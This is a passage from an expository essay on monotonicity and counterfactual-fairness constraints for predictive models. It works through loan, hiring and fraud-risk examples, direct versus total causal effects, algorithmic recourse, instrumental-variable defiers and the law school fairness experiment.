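Deployed systems also receive inputs that no real applicant could have, because a clerk may mistype an income or an applicant may lie about it. If somebody enters an income of 8 for the applicant who earns 5, and leaves her debt at 6 and her ratio at 1.2, the constraint guarantees that the mistake won't lower her score. However, a check that the three numbers agree would catch the mistake without the constraint. A monotonicity constraint doesn't protect against fraud, since it allows a false income to raise the score. An invariance constraint on the income column would stop that lie from affecting the score, as long as the applicant changed nothing else.

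In practice, a lender would probably compute the ratio from the other two entries. The mistyped income would then change the ratio to 0.75 as well, and the result would look like an ordinary applicant with a debt of 6 and an income of 8. The constraint doesn't cover this change. Under the first model above, the mistake would cut her score from 75 to 60.

The best reply is that inputs which are impossible today may become possible. Suppose every customer so far has had a leaning towards borrowing of exactly 1, so that debt has always been income plus 1, and the form has no ratio column. The lender then expands into a country where leanings vary, and sees its first customers with a debt of 6 and an income of 6. Without a constraint, the model might give them almost any score. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) shows the danger using networks trained on noisy samples of a logarithm.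 Beyond the range of the data, the unconstrained networks mostly followed the noise in the last one or two points, while the constrained ones kept rising. With the constraint, the lender would know from the first day that the new customers cannot score below old ones with the same debt and an income of 5.

This reply works for features tied together by habit or a causal law, but not for features tied by definition. No change in the economy will produce an applicant whose income differs from her debt divided by her debt-to-income ratio. The lender could change the definition, for instance by leaving student loans out of the ratio but not out of the debt column. Applicants with the same debt and ratio could then have different incomes, and the rule would apply to real pairs. The first model would still pass because it ignores the income column, and it could keep giving lower scores to people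 with higher incomes whenever their ratios differed too.

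## Which real changes does the constraint miss?

Suppose the lender deletes the ratio column, and its customers differ in how much they tend to borrow. Some applicants then have the same debt but different incomes, so the rule on income restricts the scores of real applicants. But when a customer gets a pay rise, her debt usually changes too. The rule doesn't cover a change in both, so her score can fall even though the model satisfies the constraint.

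### Two loan models

Let the lender's model be

f = 2 · income − 3 · debt,

with debt = income + u as before. A thrifty applicant with a leaning of −1 has an income of 5 and a debt of 4, so her score is 10 − 12 = −2. If her income rose to 6 and her debt stayed at 4, she would score 0. In fact her debt follows her income up to 5, and her score drops to −3. The model satisfies the constraint at every input, yet every pay rise lowers the score of the person who gets it, whatever her leaning.

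The model rewards income and penalises debt, as most lenders would want, and it would also pass a second constraint that more debt must never raise the score. The pay rise lowers the score because it brings debt with it, and the model penalises debt more than it rewards income.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose people save every extra dollar they earn, and the model is

g = −income + 3 · savings.

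Someone with an income of 5 and savings of 2 scores 1. Raising her income to 6 with her savings fixed lowers her score to 0, so the model violates the constraint. But the pay rise would also increase her savings to 3, and her score would then be 3. An auditor who enforced the constraint would reject this model even though every pay rise raises the score.

So the all-else-equal constraint and its total-effect version, under which a pay rise and everything it causes may never lower the score, are logically independent. A model can satisfy either one without the other. (With debt rising one for one, 2 · income − debt satisfies both, and −income − debt satisfies neither.)

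The total-effect version compares inputs that can occur, so it still constrains the model when columns depend on one another by definition. The earlier model that divided debt by the debt-to-income ratio passed the all-else-equal rule even though it penalised income. It fails the total-effect version because a higher income lowers the score whatever happens to debt.

If customers who borrow more after a pay rise really do default more often, the lower score is accurate and not a fault in f. But the lender can't present its rule as a promise that earning more never hurts. Cole and Williamson's worry about resentment also applies here, because the applicant would have scored higher if she had turned the pay rise down.

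### When the constraint does rule out real losses

The chain rule from calculus shows what the all-else-equal constraint leaves open. Let c₁, …, cₖ be the features that z affects. If everything is smooth, the total effect of a small rise in z is

df/dz = ∂f/∂z + (∂f/∂c₁)(dc₁/dz) + … + (∂f/∂cₖ)(dcₖ/dz).

The constraint on z restricts only the first term, the direct effect. In each of the other terms, dc/dz is how fast c changes as z rises, including any change through other features. For f, the formula gives 2 + (−3)(1) = −1, and for g, it gives −1 + (3)(1) = 2.

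If raising z lowers none of the features it affects, and f is nondecreasing in z and in each of those features, then no term in the sum is negative, so the total effect cannot be negative. This condition is sufficient even without smoothness, because we can change one feature at a time, as with the two rules on income and ratio. No step lowers the score, even if it passes through an impossible input.

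The model f fails the condition because income raises debt and debt lowers the score. But a model doesn't have to meet the condition for a pay rise to raise its score. The model 2 · income − debt fails for the same reason, and a pay rise still adds a point to its score.

To use the condition, a lender needs to know only which direction each feature moves, and epidemiologists have worked out rules for this. In *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009), one variable has a positive monotonic effect on another if raising the first never lowers the second, whatever the values of the second variable's other causes. Under the rule in *Causal Diagrams*, the sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, and it is undefined if any arrow has no sign. The path from income through debt to the score is negative and the direct path is positive, so the lender also has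 to know the sizes of these effects to determine the total effect.

People also respond differently to the same change. If most customers save more after a pay rise but a few save less, the arrow from income to savings has no sign under the strict definition, and the condition guarantees nothing. *Causal Diagrams* uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the distribution of savings across the population doesn't shift downwards when income rises. A guarantee based on this definition would apply to the distribution of scores, so some individuals could still receive lower scores after a pay rise.

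### Two people, or one person a year later

A hiring model might add two points for each year of experience and subtract three for each year of age. A 40-year-old with 15 years of experience then scores ten points higher than a 40-year-old with 10, which satisfies an all-else-equal constraint on experience. But nobody gains a year of experience without ageing a year, so everyone's score falls by a point with each year of work. The constraint compares different people of the same age, so it misses the change that every employee goes through.

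The total-effect version misses it as well. Experience doesn't cause age, since the passing of time adds to both. If a 40-year-old had skipped a two-year career break in her twenties, she would have more experience at the same age, and the model would score her higher. An employer who wants to promise staff that another year of work will not count against them needs a different rule:

f(experience + 1, age + 1) ≥ f(experience, age).

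Differences between people and changes within one person can also have opposite signs outside hiring. A person is more likely to have a heart attack while exercising than at rest, although people who exercise more have a lower risk of heart attacks.

The distinction also matters when a program advises rejected applicants on what to change. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) discusses advice to get a master's degree without getting any older. An applicant cannot follow this advice, but it can still pass a check for realistic combinations of features, because other people of the same age may well have master's degrees.

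Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose checking the change itself against records of the same people at two dates. Their measure is the average distance between the proposed change and the recorded changes most similar to it. This should count against advice to change profession and also lengthen one's tenure in the current job, even if many people have the resulting profession and tenure. They warn that such records don't show which changes people made on purpose, and that people may change in different ways once they receive advice.

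Rohrer and Murayama (2023) argue in *These are not the effects you are looking for* that records of one person over time are neither necessary nor sufficient for causal inference. An experiment that compares different people can measure an average effect without such records, and a pattern within one person's records may come from something else that changed at the same time. For example, if someone goes into debt after a pay rise, the cause may be a move to an expensive city that came with the same promotion.

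### Plotting both effects

Loftus and colleagues developed causal dependence plots to show direct and total effects side by side. The user supplies a causal model of the input features and picks one feature to vary. For each person in a dataset and each value of that feature, the program calculates what the person's other features would become, feeds the updated features to the predictive model, and plots the output. This gives one curve per person and an average curve.

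Their main example is a simulation with parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Income is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, and the other two follow the equations

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise.

If funding stays fixed, the slope of salary with respect to income is −2P, which is never positive. If funding follows income, the expected salary is 2P³ − P², with a slope of 6P² − 2P, which is positive once P exceeds 1/3. At P = 1 the direct slope is −2 and the total slope is 4. (Below 1/3 the total effect is negative but tiny. It lowers the expected salary by at most 0.04, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.)

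Loftus and colleagues then trained models on data from this simulation. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted higher salaries for higher parental incomes even with funding fixed, which is the wrong sign for the direct effect. The forest probably uses income partly as a stand-in for funding, because funding follows income so closely, especially at higher incomes, that few cases in the data have the same funding but clearly different incomes.

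Suppose a developer notices that salaries mostly rise with parental income, and so requires that a higher parental income never lower the predicted salary, all else equal. This constraint has the wrong sign. In the equation that generated the data, raising parental income alone lowers salary at every positive income. The forest comes close to meeting the constraint only because it got this direct effect wrong.

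The common plot mentioned earlier, which varies one feature and leaves the others alone, is the partial dependence plot. It provably shows direct effects. A person's direct effect is computed in two steps. The first sets the feature to its new value and lets the features it causes respond, and the second resets those features to their observed values. Features it doesn't cause never changed, so the result is the person's original row with one entry replaced. The partial dependence plot uses the same input, so the two curves are the same for every person, and so are their averages.

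This argument works for any causal model of the features, so the plots don't need one. It concerns the AI system's output, not the real outcome. It also applies to the row-by-row monotonicity check described earlier, which tests only direct effects, however many rows it covers.

The two effects also had opposite signs in a test on real data about proteins in human cells. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein from the levels of others. Raising the level of the protein PKA lowered the prediction when the other inputs stayed fixed, but raised it when the proteins that PKA affects could change in response. Two other popular explanation methods, ALE and SHAP, also showed a decrease. The increase depends on the causal diagram, which Loftus and colleagues took from earlier biological work. They show that a wrong causal model can produce a misleading plot.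 A user who is unsure which model is right can plot the range of curves from several candidate models.

### Constraining the total effect

If the features and the score are linear, a total-effect constraint is a simple inequality. Suppose the score is a · income − b · debt, and debt rises by β for each unit of income. The all-else-equal constraint requires a ≥ 0, while the total-effect constraint requires a ≥ bβ. With b = 3 and β = 1, income must count for at least 3 points instead of 2. If some customers borrow two extra dollars for each extra dollar they earn, guaranteeing this for every customer requires a ≥ 6. The lender would have to give income more weight, or debt less, than the records of past defaults justify, and its predictions would probably get worse.

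*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to neural networks. An expert specifies how the output should change with a feature, and training penalises the network when its slope differs from the expert's by more than a small margin. To constrain a total effect, the program computes the slope by the chain rule, so it needs the equations for how the other features respond to that feature.

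Kancheti and colleagues tested the method on simulated data about grape growing, where potassium has no direct effect on the yield but a small total effect. An ordinary network's estimate of this total effect had a typical error of 0.303, and the penalty reduced it to 0.016. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 82.95% to 82.10%. But they knew the right equations because they had simulated the data. On eight real datasets, where they didn't know the causal graph, they could constrain only direct effects.

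Guo and Dong (2025), in *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints*, constrain total effects at an earlier stage, when a program learns the causal model itself from data. Biologists know from experiments that the molecule PIP3 activates the protein Akt. Existing methods can require the learned model to contain a causal path from PIP3 to Akt, but it may still imply that PIP3 inhibits Akt, because a path can have either sign. Guo and Dong instead require the total effect to be positive. In a linear model with a matrix W of direct effects, the matrix of total effects is

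T = (I − W)⁻¹ − I = W + W² + W³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. W contains the direct effects, W² the effects that pass through one other variable, and so on. In the lender's first model, the entry from income to score is 2 in W and 1 × (−3) = −3 in W², and the higher powers are zero. The total effect is therefore −1, and a constraint that it be positive would exclude the model.

The formula gives one number for each pair of variables for the whole population, but in a nonlinear model the total effect can vary from person to person. Guo and Dong leave that case to future work, and they assume that the data include all common causes of the variables. They use the constraint to describe the world more accurately, whereas a lender that imposes it on a score may be overriding patterns in the data.

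### Advice that lets effects follow causes

Researchers have done more on this problem in algorithmic recourse, the study of how to tell rejected applicants what would get them a better decision. Karimi and colleagues consider advice that tells an applicant to change some features and assumes all the others stay fixed. They prove that following such advice is guaranteed to produce the promised input only if the features to be changed have no effects on others. Otherwise the applicant would also have to keep the affected features at their old values, which may be difficult or impossible. In their salary example, the applicant needs a smaller pay rise if savings are allowed to rise with salary. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes these as cases where a weaker action succeeds, and counts only changes to causes as effort, since their effects follow anyway.

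The necessary pay rise can also grow without limit. In an example from Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, a bank grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. With her spending fixed, she would need a pay rise of 0.5. But if spending rises by α for each unit of income, a pay rise of δ widens the gap by only (1 − α)δ, so she needs

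δ = 1 / (2(1 − α)).

For α = 0.5 this is 1, and for α = 0.9 it is 5. If α is 1 or more, no pay rise will get her the loan, even though the bank's formula satisfies the monotonicity constraint on income.

Methods differ in how they update a feature when its causes change. When Mahajan and colleagues search for advice, they penalise a feature for departing from the value that its causes' new values predict, instead of from its old value. But this prediction is an average over people. Suppose the average leaning towards borrowing among the lender's customers is 0. If the thrifty applicant's income rises to 6, the penalty pulls her predicted debt towards 6, although with her own leaning of −1 it would be 5. Her advice therefore still relies on a comparison with other people. Karimi and colleagues avoid this by calculating her background term from her current income and debt, then keeping it fixed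 when they recompute her debt.

*PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simpler rule, under which an effect may rise only if its cause rises too. This blocks some impossible advice, but it lets a cause rise while its effect stays the same, so advice based on a higher income with unchanged debt would still pass.

In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a change comes from features that nobody acts on directly. They used partly simulated loan data and the Taiwanese credit card records described earlier. In one experiment they ruled out direct changes to savings in the loan data and to the credit limit in the credit card data. Both still changed substantially because changes to other features affected them. The researchers chose the causal graphs and estimated the strengths of the links by regression, so the result shows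 what their causal models imply, not how borrowers reacted.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) points out that causal recourse, which accounts for how changing one feature affects others, can still recommend changes that improve the prediction without making the applicant better qualified. Avasarala and colleagues mention opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. A total-effect constraint has the same weakness, since a model that gives higher scores for dummy accounts can satisfy it.

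Even with the right causal model, a customer may see her score fall after a pay rise that helped her. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam, goes to the teaching assistants' office hours as advised, and retakes the exam two weeks later. Her ability is probably much the same, but her sleep and stress may not be. Similarly, if the lender's model is 2 · income − debt, a pay rise of one unit adds a point to the customer's score. But if her leaning towards borrowing, the background term u, also rises by 2 that year, perhaps because she has a child, her debt goes up by 3 instead of 1 and her score falls by 1. A total effect is calculated with u held fixed, so it still involves an "all else equal" assumption about everything the causal model leaves out. Plečko and colleagues instead let the background terms change between the two attempts. They estimate how closely the old and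 new terms are related from records of the same people before and after they act, when such records are available.

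## What does the dispute over monotonicity in causal inference show?

Economists and epidemiologists also assume monotonicity when they estimate the effects of treatments that people can accept or refuse. They assume that encouraging people to take a treatment never makes anyone less likely to take it. Like the lender's rule on income, this assumption requires a response to go in one direction across many different cases. Researchers have argued about it for decades, and some of their objections also apply to constraints on AI systems.

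### Instruments and defiers

*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) explains the assumption with a trial of a flu vaccine. Simply comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated patients would be misleading, because patients at higher risk are more likely to get the vaccine. The researchers therefore sent letters to randomly selected physicians, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Such a letter is an instrumental variable, or instrument. It changes who gets the treatment, is unrelated to patients' other characteristics, and affects their health only through the treatment. The last condition could fail if, for example, the letter also led physicians to warn patients to avoid exposure. *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (Bowden, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2020) points out that it can also fail in a drug trial if patients discover which treatment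 they are on and change their behaviour.

The letters raised the share of patients who got the vaccine by about 12 percentage points, from 18.9% to 30.8%. They lowered the share who went to hospital with flu-related problems by about 1.5 points. The standard estimate divides the second change by the first:

−1.5 / 12 = −0.125.

To identify which patients this effect applies to, Imbens sorts them into four types. Always-takers get the vaccine with or without a letter, and never-takers don't get it either way. Compliers get it only if their physician receives a letter, and defiers only if their physician doesn't. The monotonicity assumption is that there are no defiers. The letters then change only the compliers' treatment, so the whole drop in hospital visits comes from them. Dividing that drop by the compliers' share of patients, about 12%, gives the average effect on a complier, which economists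 call the local average treatment effect. Here the vaccine lowers a complier's risk of a hospital visit by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9 points, so the result could be due to chance.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Identifying Power of Generalized Monotonicity for Average Treatment Effects* that adding monotonicity to a valid instrument never narrows the range of possible values for the average effect on all patients, as long as the data don't contradict the assumption. For the flu vaccine that range runs from −0.24 to 0.64, so the data don't show whether vaccinating everyone would prevent hospital visits or cause them. Imbens defends reporting the effect on compliers anyway, as one would report the results of a trial that had enrolled only men. Swanson and Hernán (2014) reply in *Think Globally, Act Globally* that a physician can tell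 which patients are men but not which are compliers, and so would not know to whom the result applies.

### How defiers can reverse the estimate

Suppose that 50% of people are compliers, whom the treatment helps by 1 unit, and 30% are defiers, whom it helps by 2. The encouragement doesn't change what the other 20% do. It leads half the population to take the treatment and 30% to give it up, so uptake rises by 0.2. The compliers' gains add 0.5 × 1 to the average outcome, and the defiers' losses take away 0.3 × 2. The standard estimate is then

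(0.5 − 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.5.

The treatment helps everyone whose behaviour changes, yet the estimate is negative. Defiers bias the estimate here only because the treatment affects them differently from compliers. If it helped everyone by 1 unit, the estimate would be (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 1, which is correct.

### Would anyone respond the wrong way?

The epidemiologist James Robins described the assumption in 1989 as "often, but not always, reasonable". The statistician David Freedman was more sceptical and asked in 2006, "just why are there no defiers?" Imbens replies that in many studies the reason is clear, because the instrument is an incentive. One study used the US draft lottery to estimate how military service affects later earnings. A high draft priority makes it more difficult to stay out of the army, so it is hard to see why it would keep out someone who would otherwise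 have served.

Incentives can backfire, though. *Counting Defiers* (Christy and Kowalski, 2026) describes an imagined doctor who plans to pay patients to quit smoking, and a psychologist who warns that payments can crowd out people's own motivation. A smoker who would have quit for her own reasons might keep smoking if offered payment.

Imbens himself finds monotonicity less plausible when the instrument is not an incentive. Suppose a programme randomly assigns each applicant to one of two administrators, one of whom is stricter on average. Monotonicity requires that the more lenient administrator would admit everyone the stricter one would. But the two may read the criteria differently, and the stricter one may admit some applicants whom the other would reject. Studies that rely on random assignment of court cases to judges face the same difficulty.

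Swanson and Hernán give a medical example. Many epidemiological studies use physicians' preferences as the instrument, since patients with similar conditions get different treatments depending on whom they see. In the example, one physician usually prescribes a treatment but makes an exception for patients with diabetes. Another usually doesn't prescribe it but makes an exception for physically active patients. The four kinds of patient fare as follows:

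| Patient | Physician who usually treats | Physician who usually doesn't | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither diabetic nor active | Treats | Doesn't treat | Complier |
| Diabetic only | Doesn't treat | Doesn't treat | Never-taker |
| Active only | Treats | Treats | Always-taker |
| Diabetic and active | Doesn't treat | Treats | Defier |

Both physicians are acting reasonably, but the defier appears because a preference combines several judgements about risks and benefits, and ranking physicians from less to more inclined to treat reduces these to a single measure. Swanson and Hernán add that with many physicians, the four types aren't well defined. They would be well defined only if all physicians with the same overall preference treated any given patient the same way.

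This objection carries over to AI systems. Suppose a lender replaces its customers' income and debt with a single grade for financial standing, and promises that a better grade will never lower anyone's score. One customer's grade improves because she has paid off a loan. Another's improves because he earns much more, even though he has also borrowed more. A sensible model that also uses the underlying accounts might raise her score and lower his.

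### Several instruments at once

Some studies use more than one instrument. To estimate what a college education is worth, researchers might use both a tuition subsidy and the distance to the nearest college. The usual monotonicity assumption then requires that no change from one combination of the two to another draws some people into college while driving others out. This includes a change from a subsidy with a distant college to no subsidy with a college nearby. But one student may be able to attend only with a subsidy, while another has to live at home and can attend only if there is a college nearby. The assumption excludes any population that contains both kinds of student.

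Magne Mogstad, Alexander Torgovitsky and Christopher Walters proposed a weaker condition in 2021, partial monotonicity. It requires that a subsidy never deter anyone if the distance stays the same, and that a nearer college never deter anyone if the subsidy stays the same. Both students satisfy this condition. They prefer it because they showed that, with several instruments, the stronger assumption can hold only if everyone trades one instrument off against another in effectively the same way. They also found the stronger assumption inconsistent with data on college attendance.

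A lender's constraints on income and debt have the same form as partial monotonicity, since each lets one feature vary and holds the other fixed. The stronger assumption would correspond to a rule that any given joint change in income and debt must move every applicant's score in the same direction. A model that weighs debt more heavily for people with few savings could break this rule, because adding $10,000 to both income and debt might raise one person's score and lower another's. The lender may have good reasons to use such a model, and these would also be reasons to prefer the weaker constraint.

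The weaker constraint leaves out the same kind of case in both fields. Partial monotonicity doesn't determine what a student will do if she gains a subsidy but her family moves further from a college, just as the lender's rules don't determine what happens when income and debt rise together. Subsidy and distance can at least vary separately. But if the government paid the subsidy to exactly the students who lived far from a college, no two real students would differ in one instrument alone, and partial monotonicity would no longer restrict how they behave.

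### Can anyone find the defiers?

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that monotonicity is in general untestable. To identify a defier, a researcher would have to see what the same person does with and without encouragement on the same occasion. Testing the person twice isn't enough, because they may respond differently from one occasion to the next. One exception is when people can get a treatment only if the researchers offer it. Nobody can then take it without an offer, so there are no defiers.

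Data can still count against the assumption and the others taken together. If the letters never discouraged anyone from getting the vaccine, everyone who would get it without a letter would also get it with one. The share of patients who both get the vaccine and end up in hospital should therefore be at least as high with letters as without. Imbens reports a slight violation in the flu trial, where the shares were 2.11% with letters and 2.16% without. Such a small difference could easily arise by chance, and a larger one might only mean that the letters affected patients' health other than through the vaccine.

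Christy and Kowalski go further and use the design of an experiment to estimate the number of defiers. In their example, the doctor has six patients who smoke and offers the payment to three of them, chosen at random. Two of those three quit, as does one of the three who get no offer. A defier here is someone who would quit only without the payment. If the same rates held for all six patients, four would quit if everyone were paid and two would quit if no one were, and zero, one or two of the six could be defiers.

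There are 20 ways to choose three patients out of six. With no defiers, the group consists of two people who would quit anyway, two compliers and two who would never quit. The observed result appears only if the draw picks one of each pair, which can happen in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. With two defiers and four compliers, it appears if the draw picks two of the compliers and one of the defiers, which can happen in 6 × 2 = 12 ways. The result therefore has a probability of 40% with no defiers and 60% with two. (With one defier it is 30%.)

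An estimate of two defiers fits the data best, but Christy and Kowalski call this kind of evidence weak. If the payment made no difference to anyone, the same result would still have a probability of 45%. The doctor would need other reasons to believe in defiers before acting on a comparison like this.

### How few defiers are few enough?

Imbens argues that a few defiers do little damage if there are many more compliers. *Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment effects* (Zhu, 2021) shows that the acceptable number of defiers also depends on the size of the effect.

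One of Zhu's examples is a well-known study of how having more than two children affects parents' work. The instrument is whether the first two children are the same sex, since many parents want both a boy and a girl. Of parents with two boys or two girls, 41.1% had a third child, compared with 35.6% of parents with one of each. The standard estimate is that having more than two children lowers the probability of working at all during the year by 9.5 percentage points.

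Defiers are conceivable here, since a couple who want two sons might stop after two boys but try again after a boy and a girl. Multiplying the estimate by the difference in family size gives 0.095 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0052, so having two children of the same sex lowers the share of parents who work by about 0.52 percentage points. If 0.52% of parents are defiers who would work only if they had more children, they account for the whole drop, because they stop after two children of the same sex and don't work. Having more children might then have no effect on whether the compliers work, and with slightly more such defiers the effect could be positive.

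This is a worst case, since every defier would have to take up work because of an extra child. But Zhu proves that once the possible share of defiers exceeds the threshold, no statistical method can reliably recover the sign of the effect on compliers. Below the threshold, the sign is certain. Zhu compares this abrupt change to a phase transition. Sometimes the data show which side of the threshold a study is on. In a job-training experiment, the threshold was 2.2%, and only 1.1% of people without an offer got the training. Any defiers would have to be among that 1.1%, so there were too few to make the sign uncertain.

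Researchers can also allow for a limited number of defiers from the start. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, suggest assuming, for example, that at least 99.5% of students would do no worse in an exam if they studied for more than ten hours a week instead of five to ten. Such an assumption usually gives a range of possible answers instead of a single number.

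This kind of tolerance makes sense for an estimate but is harder to defend in a promise to individuals. If a lender with a million applicants allowed exceptions for 0.5% of them, it could lower the scores of 5,000 people for earning more. Each of them would have the complaint that the constraint was meant to prevent, however small their effect on the average.

### Monotone chances

Monotonicity also helps answer questions about what caused an outcome in an individual case. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describe three probabilities used for such questions, with smoking and cancer as the example. The probability of necessity is the chance that a smoker with cancer would not have had it without smoking. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a non-smoker without cancer would have had it if she had smoked. The probability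 of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that someone would get cancer if she smoked but not otherwise. Each depends on what would happen to the same person both with and without smoking, so even a perfect experiment generally can't determine it.

In an example trial, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. If the treatment never prevents anyone's recovery, it benefits exactly 49 − 21 = 28% of patients. Without this assumption, the results are also compatible with the treatment benefiting 49% and harming 21%.

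Watson and Beckers object that monotonicity is too demanding if some outcomes are truly random. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of recovery with the treatment and a 50% chance without it, and that the two outcomes are independent given everything about her. The probability that she would recover only without the treatment is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. She counts as a possible defier, even though the treatment improves her chances. Watson and Beckers therefore propose stochastic monotonicity, which requires that the treatment never lower anyone's chance of recovery, given all the background causes.

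If this weaker assumption holds, the recovery rate when patients and physicians choose freely must lie between the rates when everyone gets the treatment and when nobody does. In the example it is 42%, which lies between 49% and 21%. Passing this test shows only that the assumption is compatible with the data, so it could still be false.

Stochastic monotonicity can still settle a decision. Suppose a physician will use the treatment only if the share of patients who benefit is more than three times the share who are harmed. The share who benefit is always 28 percentage points larger, so the share harmed must be below 14%. The trial and the data on free choices together are consistent with harm of up to 16%, which leaves the decision open. Stochastic monotonicity lowers that limit to 11.5%, so the physician can use the treatment.

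### From single steps to the total response

If a cause acts through several steps, monotonicity at each step can guarantee a monotone response overall. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, consider yes-or-no variables in a causal order, where switching on a cause never switches off any of its direct effects. If someone switches off the first cause, its direct effects can only stay the same or switch off. Each later variable then depends on causes that have stayed the same or switched off, so it cannot switch on either. The same reasoning gave the condition under which a pay rise and everything it causes can never lower a model's score.

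Suppose a cooling fault can make a reactor overheat, and overheating can make it shut down. The reactor overheats 60% of the time with the fault and 30% without it. It shuts down 80% of the time if it overheats and 20% if it doesn't. The fault, the overheating and the shutdown have all happened, and an engineer wants to know how likely it is that fixing the fault would have prevented the shutdown. With these probabilities, which are Zhou and Sun's, the answer could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

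Monotonicity at both steps narrows the range to a single value. Every case that would overheat without the fault would also overheat with it, so the chance that this reactor would have overheated anyway is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. If it hadn't overheated, the chance of a shutdown would still have been 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. The chance of a shutdown without the fault is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%. The probability that fixing the fault would have prevented the shutdown is 37.5%, the bottom of the range.

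The lender's first model, in which a pay rise also brings debt, would fail Zhou and Sun's condition even if it measured freedom from debt instead of debt. Freedom from debt would raise the score, but higher income would reduce freedom from debt, so one of the two effects would still be negative.

### A belief about people and a demand on a model

In causal inference, monotonicity is an assumption about people, and an estimate that relies on it can be wrong if the assumption is false. Developers of an AI system can instead make monotonicity a requirement and build a model that meets it. Freedman's question is easy to answer for such a model, because its developers have ruled out defiers.

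Dawid and Musio's objection doesn't apply to a finished model, because developers can run it on the same applicant with two different incomes and compare the scores. Nobody can check a person this way. Developers can also count the applicants whose scores move the wrong way instead of inferring their number from averages. If the output is partly random, as it often is with language models, they can run each input many times and estimate how likely each answer is. That would test stochastic monotonicity directly, though a changed prompt, like a physician's preference, may combine several differences.

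But a model's total response to a pay rise also depends on what the customer does with the money. The earlier model rewarded savings but penalised income, so if a customer responds to a pay rise by saving less, her score falls. She is a defier in the step from income to savings. The lender can compute her score for any level of savings, but it can't observe both what she would save with the pay rise and what she would save without it. To promise her that a pay rise won't lower her score, the lender therefore has to assume something about how she would respond, as well as constrain its model.

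## Should the effects of a changed attribute be allowed to follow?

Invariance constraints raise the same problem as the lender's rule on income. To check that race makes no difference, a tester changes the applicant's race and leaves the rest of the form alone. But if race has affected her schooling, job and income, her other answers would probably have been different too had her race been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting these features change along with the attribute and then comparing the model's two outputs.

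### How counterfactual fairness works

Let A be the protected attribute, X the other features and Ŷ the model's prediction. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute a and features x, every other value a′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ = y with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a).

Both sides are about the same person, because both take her actual features as given. To compute the right-hand side we need a structural causal model. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example inspired by a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. A tax authority's model predicts fraud from people's incomes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose nationality N (1 for locals, 0 for immigrants) influences income through the equation

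income = 0.5 + 0.2N + u.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background. Bob's u is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Change the attribute. Set N to 0.
3. Recompute what follows. Bob's income as an immigrant would be 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Suppose Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. An all-else-equal test would compare him with an immigrant who also earns 0.9. If the test instead lets the effects of nationality follow, it compares him with an immigrant who earns 0.7, and the model treats Bob fairly if it gives both the same fraud risk. To do that, the model has to cancel out the effects of nationality.

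Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the attribute, which are variables that the attribute doesn't affect directly or indirectly. The third step doesn't change these variables, so the prediction doesn't change either. Background terms like u are non-descendants, so a model may use them if it can infer them. A model that uses descendants can also be fair, but only if their effects on the prediction cancel.

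### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried this on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict a student's first-year average grade from her earlier grades and LSAT score, without bias by race or sex. They thought race and sex affected both inputs, so no observed feature was safe to use.

They built two fair models from background terms instead. Fair K assumes that a hidden quantity, the student's knowledge, influences her earlier grades, LSAT score and first-year grades, and that it doesn't depend on race or sex. The program estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that. Fair Add makes a stronger assumption, that race and sex simply add a fixed amount to each grade or score. It predicts the earlier grades and LSAT score from race and sex, and uses only what is left over. The typical errors on the fifth of the data held back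 for testing were:

| Model | Predicts from | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Leftover parts of grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Kusner and colleagues also used the causal model behind Fair K to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because the link between sex and the scores was weak in the fitted causal model. The unaware model was closer to fair, but its predictions also shifted with race. These simulations assume the causal model is true, so they can't show whether it describes real students.

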